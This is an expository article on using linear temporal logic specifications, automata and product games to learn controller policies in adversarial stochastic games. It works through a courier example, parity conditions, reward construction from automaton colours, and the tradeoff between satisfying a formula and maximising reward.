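# Linear temporal logic constraints on learned policies in adversarial stochastic games, and their cost in reward

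## Stochastic games, temporal logic and the two aims of a policy

A policy is a rule by which an agent picks its next action. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error, usually guided by a reward, a number that the designer assigns to what happens at each step. The designer can also state what the agent should do in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. An LTL formula can express "never crash, and keep delivering", for instance, and every infinite sequence of events either satisfies or violates it. Researchers in control engineering, program verification and machine learning study how an agent can learn to satisfy such a formula, how much reward it gives up by doing so, and what guarantees they can give for a policy learned from limited experience. Much of this work assumes that the agent's environment is random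 but not adversarial. The stochastic game is the standard model for the harder case, in which the agent also faces an opponent.

Shapley introduced stochastic games in *Stochastic Games* (1953), which Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), credit with the first general dynamic model of a game. Amir Pnueli brought LTL into computer science in 1977 as a way to specify what a program should do. The logicians Alonzo Church and Richard Büchi each posed the synthesis problem, which is to construct a system that meets a given specification. This problem can be treated as a game in which one player makes the system's decisions and the other controls everything the system does not. A correct system is then a winning policy for the first player. Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, give this connection as a main reason computer scientists care about endless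 games on graphs.

### Controller, adversary and chance

*Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the turn-based form of the model. The game has a finite set of states, and each state belongs either to the controller, the player whose policy someone wants to learn, or to the adversary. At every step the owner of the current state s picks an available action a, and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), which may be known or unknown. Play never ends. Each state has a label, the set of basic facts that hold there, such as "charging" or "crashed". Both players see the current state and everything that led up to it.

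In Shapley's original games, the players choose their actions simultaneously, and the best policies generally have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* (2024) traces the turn-based variant to Gillette in 1957.

The adversary can represent anything the designer cannot describe with probabilities, not only a malicious person. A carmaker with good records on burst tyres can model a burst as a chance event. If it has no reliable figures for how the driver in the next lane will react, it can model that reaction as the adversary's choice. This makes the controller pessimistic, because it prepares for the worst driver rather than the typical one.

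A game in which the adversary owns no states, or never has more than one action to choose from, is a Markov decision process (MDP), the one-player model used in most reinforcement learning. The controller also faces an MDP when the adversary follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. If both players follow such policies, no choices remain and the game becomes a Markov chain, whose long-run behaviour can be calculated.

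In general, a policy takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each available action. A *memoryless* policy uses only the current state. A *finite-memory* policy also keeps a memory state, drawn from a finite set, and updates it at each step. Either kind may be deterministic, always picking one action, or randomised. Memory matters when a task has stages. Suppose a robot must visit the entrance and then the workspace, and both lie off the same corridor. At the junction it has to turn left the first time and right the second. A deterministic memoryless policy cannot do this because it always picks the same action at the junction.

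### Return, average and worst case

Two ways of adding up an endless stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … dominate the field. The *discounted return* is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 5 is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Early rewards count most: everything after the first 22 steps carries less than a tenth of the total weight. The *mean payoff* is the long-run average reward per step, so the same stream scores 5, and anything that happens in the first thousand steps, or the first million, drops out of the score altogether unless it changes what comes later. (Averages can wobble for ever without settling, and the usual definition then takes the lowest level to which they keep returning.)

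Because chance plays a part, a policy's score is an expected value; because the adversary plays a part, it is an expected value against somebody. The convention here is the *worst case*: the lowest expected return that any adversary policy can force on the given controller policy. The *value* of the game is the best worst case the controller can achieve,

value = sup over controller policies, inf over adversary policies, of the expected return,

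with "sup" and "inf" standing for the highest and lowest levels that the players can reach or at least approach. It makes no difference which player commits to a policy first. Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, attribute this to a theorem of Maitra and Sudderth, which holds for any bounded score, subject to a mild technical condition.

In turn-based games with discounted return or mean payoff, both players have optimal policies that are memoryless and deterministic. Bertrand and colleagues trace the discounted case to Shapley and the mean-payoff case to Liggett and Lippman in 1969. *On Memoryless Quantitative Objectives* (2011) finds that, within a large class of payoffs that weight successive rewards by a fixed sequence of coefficients, these two are essentially the only ones for which both players can always play optimally without memory.

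Simple policies do not make the games easy to solve. Deciding whether a turn-based stochastic game has at least a given value is in NP ∩ coNP, meaning that both "yes" and "no" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. Nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem as of October 2026, when *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) compared the situation to that of linear programming in the 1970s, just before the ellipsoid method. Kwiatkowska (2016), in *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, reports that practical tools use value iteration, which starts with a guess at every state's value and repeatedly improves the guesses.

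### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula describes a run, the infinite sequence of states that one play of the game produces, and all it can draw on is the sequence of labels. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give the grammar as

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | Xφ | Gφ | Fφ | φ U φ

where a is any basic fact and ¬, ∧ and ∨ are the ordinary "not", "and" and "or". The remaining four symbols deal with time. Their meaning at step i of a run is as follows.

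- Xφ ("next") holds if φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some step j, now or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.
- Fφ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step. It abbreviates "true U φ".
- Gφ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step. It abbreviates ¬F¬φ: at no point does φ fail.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Passengers who keep their belts on until the plane has parked satisfy *belt* U *parked*, which on this definition also requires the plane to park eventually. "After amber the light turns red" becomes G(*amber* → X *red*), where the arrow means "if … then". Bozkurt and colleagues list typical robot tasks that also translate directly. "First go to the entrance and then go to the workspace" is F(*entrance* ∧ F *workspace*). "If the battery is low, go to the charger" is G(*low*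 → F *charger*), which sets no deadline for reaching the charger.

The operators get most of their expressive power from nesting. GF *a* means that at every moment *a* is still to come, so it happens infinitely often, as when someone takes the bins out again and again. FG *a* is stronger because it requires *a* to hold at every moment from some point on. Yang and colleagues use FG *a* for a standard control exercise in which a motor must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there.

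In 1987, Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted LTL formulas into seven classes, four of which differ in how much of a run an observer must watch to know whether it satisfies the formula.

| Class | When the verdict comes | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | Within a fixed number of steps H, either way | *a* ∧ X*a* | The alarm rings for two steps from the start |
| Safety | A violation shows after finitely many steps; satisfaction never does | G *a* | The pole stays up |
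| Guarantee | Satisfaction shows after finitely many steps; a violation never does | F *a* | The car reaches the goal |
| Recurrence | Possibly never, either way | GF *a* | The bins go out infinitely often |

The table describes typical members because the classes overlap. The finitary formulas are exactly those that belong to both safety and guarantee, and recurrence contains all three smaller classes. A formula belongs to recurrence if there is a set of "good" finite histories such that a run satisfies the formula exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are good. For GF *a*, the good histories are those that end with *a*. No finite history can show whether a run satisfies GF *a*, however often *a* occurs in it. This matters a great deal for a learner, whose experience is always finite.

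In a stochastic game, a policy's *satisfaction probability* is the chance that the run satisfies the formula. Unless stated otherwise, this means the chance against the most damaging adversary. A policy is *almost-sure winning* if that probability is 1. A run that violates the formula may still be possible, just as a fair coin tossed forever could land tails every time, even though the probability of this is 0.

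Worst-case reasoning can favour odd behaviour. In an example from Bozkurt and colleagues, a robot starts at an entrance and should eventually reach a point after which it is always charging (FG *charging*). If it goes down, it is sure to reach a charging station, but the adversary can always move it from there to the workspace, so the satisfaction probability is 0. Going up is the better policy because it gives the robot a 0.1 probability of getting stuck forever in a spot that happens to have power, which satisfies the specification.

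Yang and colleagues note that optimal policies for LTL formulas generally need memory, unlike optimal policies for discounted return. The standard remedy is to translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress on the formula, and give the policy the machine's state as an additional input.

### The courier game

A small game shows how the two aims conflict. The controller is a courier who works from a depot and chooses one of three actions each round.

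- *Idle* earns a reward of 5 and delivers nothing.
- *Long route* earns 4 and makes a delivery. Nothing can go wrong.
- *Short route* earns 10 and makes a delivery, but passes through a spot where the adversary chooses between letting the courier pass and pushing. A push causes a crash with probability 0.1. A crash is permanent, and every later reward is 0.

The courier collects the reward on setting out, so a round that ends in a crash still pays 10. The discount factor is 0.9 per round. As a stochastic game this needs four states: the depot, with an empty label; the long road, with the label *deliver*; the short road, also with the label *deliver* and the only state where the adversary moves; and the wreck, with the label *crash*, which no action leaves. Apart from the wreck, every state leads back to the depot, either at once or after the trip. Both the discount and the average count rounds,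 so the adversary's turn on the short road adds no extra discounting. The specification is

G ¬*crash* ∧ GF *deliver*

or "never crash, and deliver infinitely often". The first half is a safety formula and the second a recurrence formula. Together they form a recurrence formula, whose good histories are those that end in a delivery and contain no crash.

Since the courier makes real choices only at the depot, there are just three deterministic memoryless policies: always idle, always take the long route, always take the short route. Idling for ever returns 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, and the long route returns 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. The adversary has no say in either. On the short route a push can only hurt the courier's future, so the worst adversary pushes every time. Write V for the return from the depot. The courier gets 10 now, reaches the next round in one piece with probability 0.9, and discounts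 that round by another 0.9:

V = 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V = 10/0.19 ≈ 52.6.

The three policies rank differently under the formula. An idle courier never crashes, but it also never delivers, so its satisfaction probability is 0. The long route satisfies both halves of the formula with probability 1. A courier on the short route survives n pushes with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35 per cent after ten rounds and roughly 3 in 100,000 after a hundred. Over an endless run it crashes with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is also 0.

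| Constant policy | Worst-case discounted return | Worst-case mean payoff | Worst-case satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Long route | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| Short route | about 52.6 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the short route maximizes the courier's discounted return. Idling for one round and then going back to the short route yields 5 + 0.9 × 52.6 ≈ 52.4, slightly less than the 52.6 from taking the short route throughout. Idling overtakes the short route for any discount factor above 10/11. Under mean payoff the short route comes last, because the good rounds before the crash don't affect the average over an endless run. The long route never comes first under either criterion, because idling yields one unit more in every round. Reward alone would therefore never select the long route, which is the only one of the three constant policies that satisfies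 the formula. The courier can also mix idling with long-route deliveries, though finding the best mix is subtler than the table suggests.

Yang and colleagues say that researchers turned to LTL because desired behaviour is difficult to encode in a reward function, and Bozkurt and colleagues want the task stated explicitly so that the specified aim does not drift from the intended one. In the courier game, a designer could try to repair the reward without using logic. A bonus of 2 for each delivery raises the return of the long route to 60, which beats idling. The short route earns the bonus too, so a crash needs a penalty. If a push causes a crash with probability 0.1, any penalty above 6, charged in the round of the crash, makes the long route best. If the probability is 0.01, the short route earns more, and the penalty must exceed 546. In reinforcement learning the designer normally doesn't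 know the crash probability, so could not pick the right penalty in advance, whereas the formula is the same in both games. However, a courier who delivers once every thousand rounds satisfies GF *deliver*, as does one who delivers every round, so the designer still needs the reward to prefer one of them.

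## Turning a formula into a product game

An LTL formula applies to an entire infinite run, but a controller has to act at every step, so it needs to keep track of the formula's status during the run. An automaton translated from the formula does this. A program runs the automaton in step with the game, which produces a combined game called the *product game*. The program then solves the product game and translates the resulting policy back to the original game. The product game replaces the formula with a number on each state and a rule about which numbers may recur forever.

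### From formula to automaton

A deterministic automaton has a finite set Q of states, a starting state q₀ and a transition function δ. When it reads the label ℓ in state q, it moves to state δ(q, ℓ). Its *acceptance condition* depends on what happens infinitely often, because the run never ends and so has no final state to check. Three such conditions are in common use.

| Condition | Marks on the automaton | A run passes when |
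|---|---|---|
| Büchi | A set B of transitions | It uses transitions in B infinitely often |
| Rabin | Pairs of sets (C₁, B₁), …, (Cₖ, Bₖ) | For at least one pair, it uses Cᵢ only finitely often and Bᵢ infinitely often |
| Parity | A colour 0, 1, 2, … on every transition | The largest colour it sees infinitely often is odd |

(The marks can also sit on states. Some authors look at the smallest colour, or let even colours win, which changes nothing of substance.)

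Two automaton states, *intact* and *wrecked*, are enough for the courier's specification, G ¬*crash* ∧ GF *deliver*. The automaton starts in *intact* and stays there with colour 0 on an empty label and colour 1 on *deliver*. The label *crash* moves it to *wrecked*, where it stays on every label, and all of these transitions have colour 0. The largest recurring colour is therefore 1 exactly when deliveries continue forever and no crash occurs. With only the colours 0 and 1, parity acceptance is the same as Büchi acceptance.

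A higher colour overrides lower ones if it keeps appearing. In the courier game no action leaves the wreck, so "never crash" is equivalent to "see the label *crash* only finitely often". A single-state automaton could therefore handle the task, with colour 2 for *crash*, 1 for *deliver* and 0 for the empty label. Infinitely many deliveries would satisfy the task only if colour 2 eventually stopped appearing.

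Some formulas, such as FG *a*, need more than a deterministic Büchi automaton. Suppose one accepted exactly the runs that satisfy FG *a*. After any finite sequence of labels, it must eventually use a marked transition if every later label contains *a*, because the resulting run satisfies the formula. We can therefore build a run that forever alternates between one label without *a* and enough labels containing *a* to reach another marked transition. The automaton uses marked transitions infinitely often and so accepts this run, but *a* fails infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

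Parity automata can represent every LTL formula, because parity conditions cover all ω-regular properties, which include everything LTL can express (Chatterjee, Doyen and Vardi, 2015, *The Complexity of Synthesis from Probabilistic Components*). The negation of a parity condition is also a parity condition, so both players' objectives have the same form. The adversary wants the largest recurring colour to be even, and adding 1 to every colour turns this into an ordinary parity condition. Rabin conditions lack this symmetry, since the negation of a Rabin condition is not always a Rabin condition.

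### Running the game and the automaton together

A state of the product game is a pair (s, q), where s is the current state of the original game and q is the automaton's state just before it reads the label of s. Whoever owns s also owns (s, q) and has the same actions there. Play starts at (s₀, q₀). If L(s) is the label of s, the transition rule is

P×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s)), and 0 otherwise.

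The next state s′ has the same probabilities as in the original game, and the automaton's move is deterministic. The colour of (s, q) is the colour of the automaton's transition from q on reading L(s), and the controller wins if the largest colour that occurs infinitely often is odd.

In the courier game, four game states and two automaton states give eight pairs, of which play can reach five.

| Product state | Who chooses | Colour | Next state |
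|---|---|---|---|
| (depot, intact) | Courier | 0 | Idle: the same state. Long route: (long road, intact). Short route: (short road, intact) |
| (long road, intact) | Nobody | 1 | (depot, intact) |
| (short road, intact) | Adversary | 1 | Pass: (depot, intact). Push: (depot, intact) with probability 0.9, (wreck, intact) with probability 0.1 |
| (wreck, intact) | Nobody | 0 | (wreck, wrecked) |
| (wreck, wrecked) | Nobody | 0 | The same state |

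The state (wreck, intact) lasts for one step because the automaton reads the label *crash* only as play leaves it.

To use a memoryless product policy in the original game, the controller runs the automaton alongside the game. It starts with memory q₀. In game state s with memory q, it takes the action the policy prescribes at (s, q) and then updates its memory to δ(q, L(s)). This works because the controller can see every state and therefore its label; games with hidden states need other methods. The courier's depot requirement needs only one automaton state, so the courier can satisfy the formula without memory, though it may need some when reward also matters. The robot has to visit the entrance and then the workspace, so its automaton is in one state before the robot reaches the entrance and in another afterward. The junction therefore becomes two product states, and a memoryless product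 policy can turn a different way in each.

The product preserves satisfaction probabilities because the automaton is deterministic. A run s₀s₁s₂… of the original game determines the sequence q₀q₁q₂…, so each run has exactly one counterpart in the product. Each step has the same probability in both runs, so every finite prefix is equally likely in both games, and the probabilities of finite prefixes determine those of all events concerning infinite runs. The product run also meets the parity condition exactly when the original run satisfies the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues conclude that, for any pair of policies in the product, the probability of meeting the parity condition equals the probability of satisfying the formula in the original game. Adversary policies also carry over in both directions, since the history of the original game determines the automaton's state. The worst case for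 a given controller policy is thus the same in both games, and so is the best worst case that the controller can secure.

The automaton's state gives the adversary a memory as well. Bozkurt (2024), in *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, returns to the robot that an adversary can remove from its charging station, and gives it the easier task

(FG *working* ∧ GF *charging*) ∨ FG *charging*.

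At the station, the robot works and charges at once. The adversary can switch it off, so that it charges without working, or move it to the workspace, where it works without charging. After either move, the robot returns to the station, switched on. The adversary loses if it always makes the same move. The robot charges without interruption if it is always switched off, and works without interruption if it is always moved. The adversary can win by alternating between the two moves, because this interrupts both the working and the charging again and again.

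The adversary needs memory to alternate between switching the robot off and moving it in the original game, but not in the product. Bozkurt's parity automaton has two states and changes state after each interruption, so the adversary can switch the robot off in one automaton state and move it in the other. The largest colour in the resulting cycle is 2, so the controller loses. The task could instead be written as a Rabin condition on the original game's states, requiring that once the robot is at the station, either it is switched off only finitely often or it goes to the workspace only finitely often. That version needs no automaton, but a program that searched only memoryless adversary policies would then wrongly report a win for the controller.

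### Automata that guess

Much of the work on MDPs uses a *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton*, which has a simpler acceptance condition than a parity automaton. The automaton can make free jumps, which the labels do not determine, from its initial part to its accepting part. The accepting part contains all the marked transitions, and the label determines every move within it. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) point out in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* that Büchi acceptance translates easily into reaching a goal, which suits reinforcement learning, whereas parity acceptance has no such natural translation into rewards.

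Hahn and colleagues let the controller choose each jump by picking the automaton's next state together with its own action, so it has to guess how the run will continue. A wrong guess can cause a run that satisfies the formula to be rejected, but no guess can cause a violating run to be accepted. The best probability in the product can therefore be lower than the true one, but not higher.

The formula FG *a* ∨ FG *b* requires one of the two facts, *a* or *b*, to eventually become true and stay true forever. Bozkurt draws a limit-deterministic automaton for this formula with two jumps out of its initial part. After one jump, every later label must contain *a*, and after the other, every later label must contain *b*. Any label that breaks this requirement leads to a dead state. The controller can delay the jump for any number of steps, but if it never jumps, the automaton never takes a marked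 transition.

In the next example, the controller has no choice of action. The adversary starts in state x, labelled *a*. At each step it can stay there or move to state y, labelled *b*, which it can never leave. Every run is either *a* forever or some number of *a*'s followed by *b* forever. All of these runs satisfy the formula, so it holds with probability 1 whatever the adversary does.

In the product, the controller does have a decision to make, and it always loses:

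- If it bets on *a* while play is at x, the adversary moves to y, and the first *b* kills the run.
- If it bets on *b* while play is at x, the adversary stays, and the next *a* kills the run.
- If it waits for the adversary to move first, the adversary stays at x for ever, and the automaton never leaves its initial part.

The adversary can respond like this because both players see the product state, which includes the automaton's state. The product therefore gives a satisfaction probability of 0 for a formula that every run of the game satisfies.

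Suppose instead that chance moves play from x to y with probability p at each step. If p is above 0, the move eventually happens with probability 1, and the controller can wait for it and then bet on *b*. If p is 0, the controller can bet on *a* at once. It wins with probability 1 in both cases. The same idea works in any finite MDP. With probability 1 the run eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting, and a controller that waits until then can see which bet is safe. Chance, which Hahn and colleagues call "blind nature", cannot react to the bet, whereas an opponent can exploit it. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) finds the same obstacle for another kind of automaton: as long as the opponent can still move, the controller cannot reach a set of states where it is sure to win.

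A deterministic parity automaton avoids this problem by switching hypotheses when one fails. For FG *a* ∨ FG *b* it needs two states, *tracking a* and *tracking b*. In *tracking a*, a label that contains *a* gets colour 1 and keeps the state unchanged, while any other label gets colour 2 and switches the automaton to *tracking b*. In *tracking b* the roles of *a* and *b* are reversed. If one of the facts eventually holds for ever, the automaton switches only finitely often, so the largest recurring colour is 1. If neither does, it keeps switching and colour 2 recurs. In the game above, the adversary's single move causes a single 2, so the controller wins with probability 1.

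Commitment can do the same damage with a deterministic automaton if the learning method adds it later. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses Rabin automata because limit-deterministic automata do not carry over to games. When there are several Rabin pairs, the method makes a copy of the game for each pair and lets the controller switch copies only finitely often, so the controller must eventually settle on one pair. This guarantees only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, and Bozkurt's thesis contains a game where the bound is 0 but the true probability is 1. In that game, the adversary repeatedly chooses between states s₁ and s₂. One pair requires visiting s₁ infinitely often; the other requires visiting s₂ infinitely often and s₁ only finitely often. Every run satisfies one of the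 pairs, but the adversary can defeat whichever pair the controller settles on.

Some nondeterministic automata can still be used in a product game. An automaton is *good for games* if combining it with any game preserves the winner (*Good for Games Automata*, 2019). All deterministic automata qualify. A nondeterministic automaton qualifies if some rule can choose its free moves from the labels read so far and still accept every run that the automaton could accept if it knew the future labels. This is difficult because each guess has to suit all possible futures (*How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?*, 2017). *On the Succinctness of Alternating Parity Good-for-Games Automata* (2020) gives a simple example of an automaton that fails because it has to choose at the outset between "*a* occurs infinitely often" and "*a* occurs finitely often". One of the two always holds, so the automaton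 accepts every sequence, but no finite history shows which choice is right. A rule that uses only past labels works on each run separately, so it remains valid when the game also contains chance.

*Good-for-games ω-Pushdown Automata* (2020) credits the idea of good-for-games automata to Henzinger and Piterman in 2006 and reports later findings on how much smaller they can be than deterministic automata. The reduction is at most quadratic with Büchi acceptance, but can be exponential with co-Büchi acceptance, where certain transitions may occur only finitely often.

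For an MDP a weaker property is enough. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton *good for MDPs* if, in every finite MDP, the best probability in the product equals the best probability of satisfying the formula. Deterministic automata, good-for-games automata, and limit-deterministic automata that meet a few side conditions were already known to have this property. Hahn and colleagues add "slim" automata, which never have more than two successors and are in general neither limit-deterministic nor good for games. Some automata lack the property. In one of their examples, the controller has to predict whether the next label will be *a* or *b*. The automaton accepts every sequence of *a*'s and *b*'s, but if a fair coin picks the labels, the controller's predictions go wrong with probability 1, so the best probability in the product is 0.

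### Solving the product when the probabilities are known

Once both players have fixed memoryless policies, the product is a Markov chain. A *recurrent component* is a set of states that play cannot leave and in which every state leads to every other. With probability 1, the run enters one of these components and then visits all of its states infinitely often. A component is accepting if its largest colour is odd. The satisfaction probability is therefore the probability of reaching an accepting component, and solving a system of linear equations gives its value.

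In the courier example, an idle courier stays in a component containing only (depot, intact), which has colour 0, so the courier loses. On the long route, play alternates between the depot and a state of colour 1, so the courier wins. The short route also gives an accepting component if the adversary always lets the courier pass. If the adversary always pushes, the only recurrent component is (wreck, wrecked), and play reaches it with probability 1.

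Checking these few cases is enough to solve the game because both players in a turn-based stochastic parity game have optimal policies that are memoryless and deterministic. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) restates this result and builds on it. The courier's product has only six pairs of such policies, because the courier has three and the adversary has two. In general, the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of states, so a program needs a more efficient method than trying them all.

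Whether the controller can win almost surely depends only on which transitions have positive probability. Changing one positive probability to another leaves a Markov chain's recurrent components the same, and the same components remain reachable. The chain ends in a rejecting component with probability 0 exactly when it cannot reach one. This extends from single chains to the whole game because memoryless policies are enough for both players.

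A program can therefore find the almost-sure winning states from the transition graph alone. For a Büchi condition, it repeats two steps on the remaining states until no more are discarded. It first keeps only the states from which the controller can ensure a positive probability of reaching colour 1 whatever the adversary does. It then discards every state from which the adversary can force a positive probability of reaching a discarded state.

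In the courier's product, the first step discards both wreck states, since neither leads to colour 1. The second discards the short road, where a push can lead to the wreck. The depot remains because the courier can decline the short route, and the long road remains because it leads only to the depot. Another round discards nothing, so the courier can win almost surely from exactly these two states. The result would be the same if a push caused a crash with probability one in a billion instead of 0.1. If a push never caused a crash, the courier could also win from the short road, so the method requires knowing exactly which probabilities are 0. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues describe an earlier learning algorithm that assumed a known transition graph so that it could compute the winning states before learning began.

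When the controller cannot win almost surely, the exact probabilities matter. The robot whose best option was to get stuck beside a power supply satisfied its formula with probability 0.1, because that was its chance of getting stuck. In an MDP, a convenient way to compute such probabilities is to find the sets of states in which the controller can stay and win, and then maximise the probability of reaching one of them.

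This shortcut does not work in a game. Suppose the adversary owns a state of colour 1, where it can stay or gamble. Gambling leads with probability 1/2 to a state where the controller is certain to win, and otherwise to one where it is certain to lose. If the adversary stays forever, colour 1 recurs and the controller wins, so the adversary gambles and the true value is 1/2. Under the shortcut, the adversary would only try to keep the controller from reaching the state where it is certain to win. It would therefore stay forever, and the computed value would be 0.

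Turning the problem into one about reaching a target takes a more careful construction. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* converts any stochastic parity game into a simple stochastic game, in which the controller only has to reach a target state. The value iteration that Kwiatkowska describes can then approximate the answer.

### What the construction costs

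The automaton can be far larger than the formula. An LTL formula whose length grows roughly with n² can require that the n-bit code typed after a signal match one of the codes displayed before it. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which displayed code will be typed and store only that one, so its number of states grows roughly as 2ⁿ. A deterministic automaton cannot guess, so by the time of the signal it must have recorded exactly which codes have appeared. There are 2ⁿ codes and hence 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of them, which is more than four billion for five-bit codes.

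This growth is *doubly exponential*, an exponential of an exponential. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) describes the traditional translation from the formula to a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, then to a deterministic parity automaton, and notes that each step causes an exponential blowup that no method can avoid in general. Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2017), in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata*, go through a limit-deterministic automaton instead. This avoids the intricate standard procedure for making automata deterministic, but the growth is still doubly exponential in the worst case.

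The blow-up depends on the length of the formula. With |S| game states and |Q| automaton states, the product has at most |S| × |Q| states, so for a fixed formula this bound grows only linearly with the size of the game. The courier's formula needs two automaton states, however many towns the game has. For long formulas, no construction can avoid the worst case in general, because deciding whether any controller can satisfy an LTL formula against every behaviour of its surroundings is complete for doubly exponential time, even without chance.

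Solving the product game takes computation beyond that needed to build it. Deciding whether the controller can satisfy the parity condition with at least a given probability is in NP ∩ coNP, measured in the size of the product, and *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) adds that the exact value can be computed in exponential time. Short certificates exist because both players have memoryless optimal policies. A memoryless policy for the controller can prove that it reaches the required probability. Fixing that policy leaves an MDP in which only the adversary has choices, and the worst case can be found in polynomial time. A memoryless policy for the adversary can similarly prove that the controller falls short.

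Nobody has a generally accepted polynomial-time method for finding these policies. Even for parity games without chance, the best known algorithms took more than quasipolynomial time for decades, until Calude, Jain, Khoussainov, Li and Stephan found one in 2017 that Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024) calls "near polynomial". Van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, announced a polynomial-time algorithm whose running time grows as n²(n + m) for n states and m transitions. Two months later, *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) still described the problem as having no known polynomial-time algorithm. Even if van der Heijden's algorithm is correct, it does not cover games with chance.

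## Learning to satisfy a formula by rewarding acceptance

A program needs a product game's transition probabilities, or at least its transition graph, to solve the game, and a learner usually starts with neither. The learner can still play in the product game because it observes the label of every state and is given the formula, which lets it run the automaton as it explores. But reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards that arrive step by step, whereas a parity condition depends on which colours recur forever. Researchers therefore attach rewards and discount factors to the automaton's colours, chosen so that the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. This approach maximises only that probability and ignores the courier's pay.

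### Rewards and discounts from colours

Bozkurt and colleagues pick a small number ε between 0 and 1. If the automaton has κ colours, numbered 0 to κ − 1, then a state of colour c has

discount factor = 1 − ε^(κ−c)

reward = ε^(κ−c) if c is odd, and 0 if c is even.

The discount factor varies from state to state, so the weight of a later reward is the product of the discount factors of all the states before it.

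Suppose each visit to a state of colour c stops the run with probability ε^(κ−c). The expected return equals the probability that the run stops on an odd colour. A visit to one colour is 1/ε times as likely to stop the run as a visit to the colour below it, so when ε is very small, the run almost always stops on the largest colour that keeps recurring.

The courier's automaton has two colours. A delivery gives a reward of ε and has discount factor 1 − ε, while every other state gives no reward and has discount factor 1 − ε². With ε = 0.01, the worst-case returns from the depot are 0.99 for the long route, 0.09 for the short route and 0 for idling. With ε = 0.001, they are 0.999, 0.01 and 0, closer to the true satisfaction probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.

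The proof that this works in general starts by fixing a deterministic memoryless policy for each player. The product is then a Markov chain, and the run enters a recurrent component with probability 1 and stays there. Let k be the largest colour in that component, s a state of colour k, and n the average number of steps between visits to s. The referee stops the run at s with probability r = ε^(κ−k).

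If k is odd, the component is accepting. The return is lowest if all its other states have the even colour k − 1, where the referee stops with probability εr. The return v from s therefore satisfies

v ≥ r + (1 − r)(1 − εr)ⁿ v, which gives v ≥ 1/(1 + nε(1 − r)).

This bound tends to 1 as ε tends to 0. (The manuscript and Bozkurt's thesis both print a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the lower bound above 1.) If k is even, the same reasoning with the roles of the colours swapped gives v ≤ nε, which tends to 0. The run passes through m states on average before reaching the component, and the referee stops it at each with probability at most ε, so the chance of an early stop is at most mε. In the limit, the return is the probability of reaching an accepting component, which is the satisfaction probability.

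That covers one pair of policies, but a finite product has only finitely many deterministic memoryless pairs, so there is a smallest non-zero gap between their satisfaction probabilities. If every pair's return differs from its satisfaction probability by less than half that gap, a pair with a higher probability also has a higher return. A controller policy that maximizes worst-case return therefore also maximizes worst-case satisfaction probability.

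### How small ε has to be

The theorem guarantees that a small enough ε exists but does not specify how small. An example is a choice between two options under the formula GF *deliver*. Option A always delivers at every 50th step. Option B delivers at every step, but with probability 0.1 it breaks down at the start and never delivers. Before each delivery, A passes through 49 states of colour 0, which multiply the value of what follows by x = (1 − ε²)⁴⁹. A's return is xε/(1 − (1 − ε)x).

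| Option | Satisfaction probability | Return at ε = 0.01 | Return at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delivers every 50 steps | 1 | about 0.67 | about 0.95 |
| B: delivers every step, 10 per cent risk of failing at the outset | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At ε = 0.01, a learner that maximises return wrongly picks B. It picks correctly once ε falls below about 0.0023. If A delivered every 5,000 steps, ε would have to be below about 0.00002. How small ε must be depends on how long the good policies take between deliveries and how close the competing probabilities are, and neither is known in advance. Choosing an extremely small ε to be safe makes the rewards tiny and pushes the discount factors towards 1, which slows learning.

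For MDPs, Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, give explicit values. They use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. Each accepting state pays a reward of at most U and has a discount factor of 1 minus that reward, while all other states have discount factor γ. It is enough to set

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C × N + D).

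Here C is the expected number of accepting states the run visits before it gets stuck in a rejecting component, D is the expected number of non-accepting states it visits before it reaches an accepting component, and N is the expected number of steps between visits to accepting states once it is in an accepting component.

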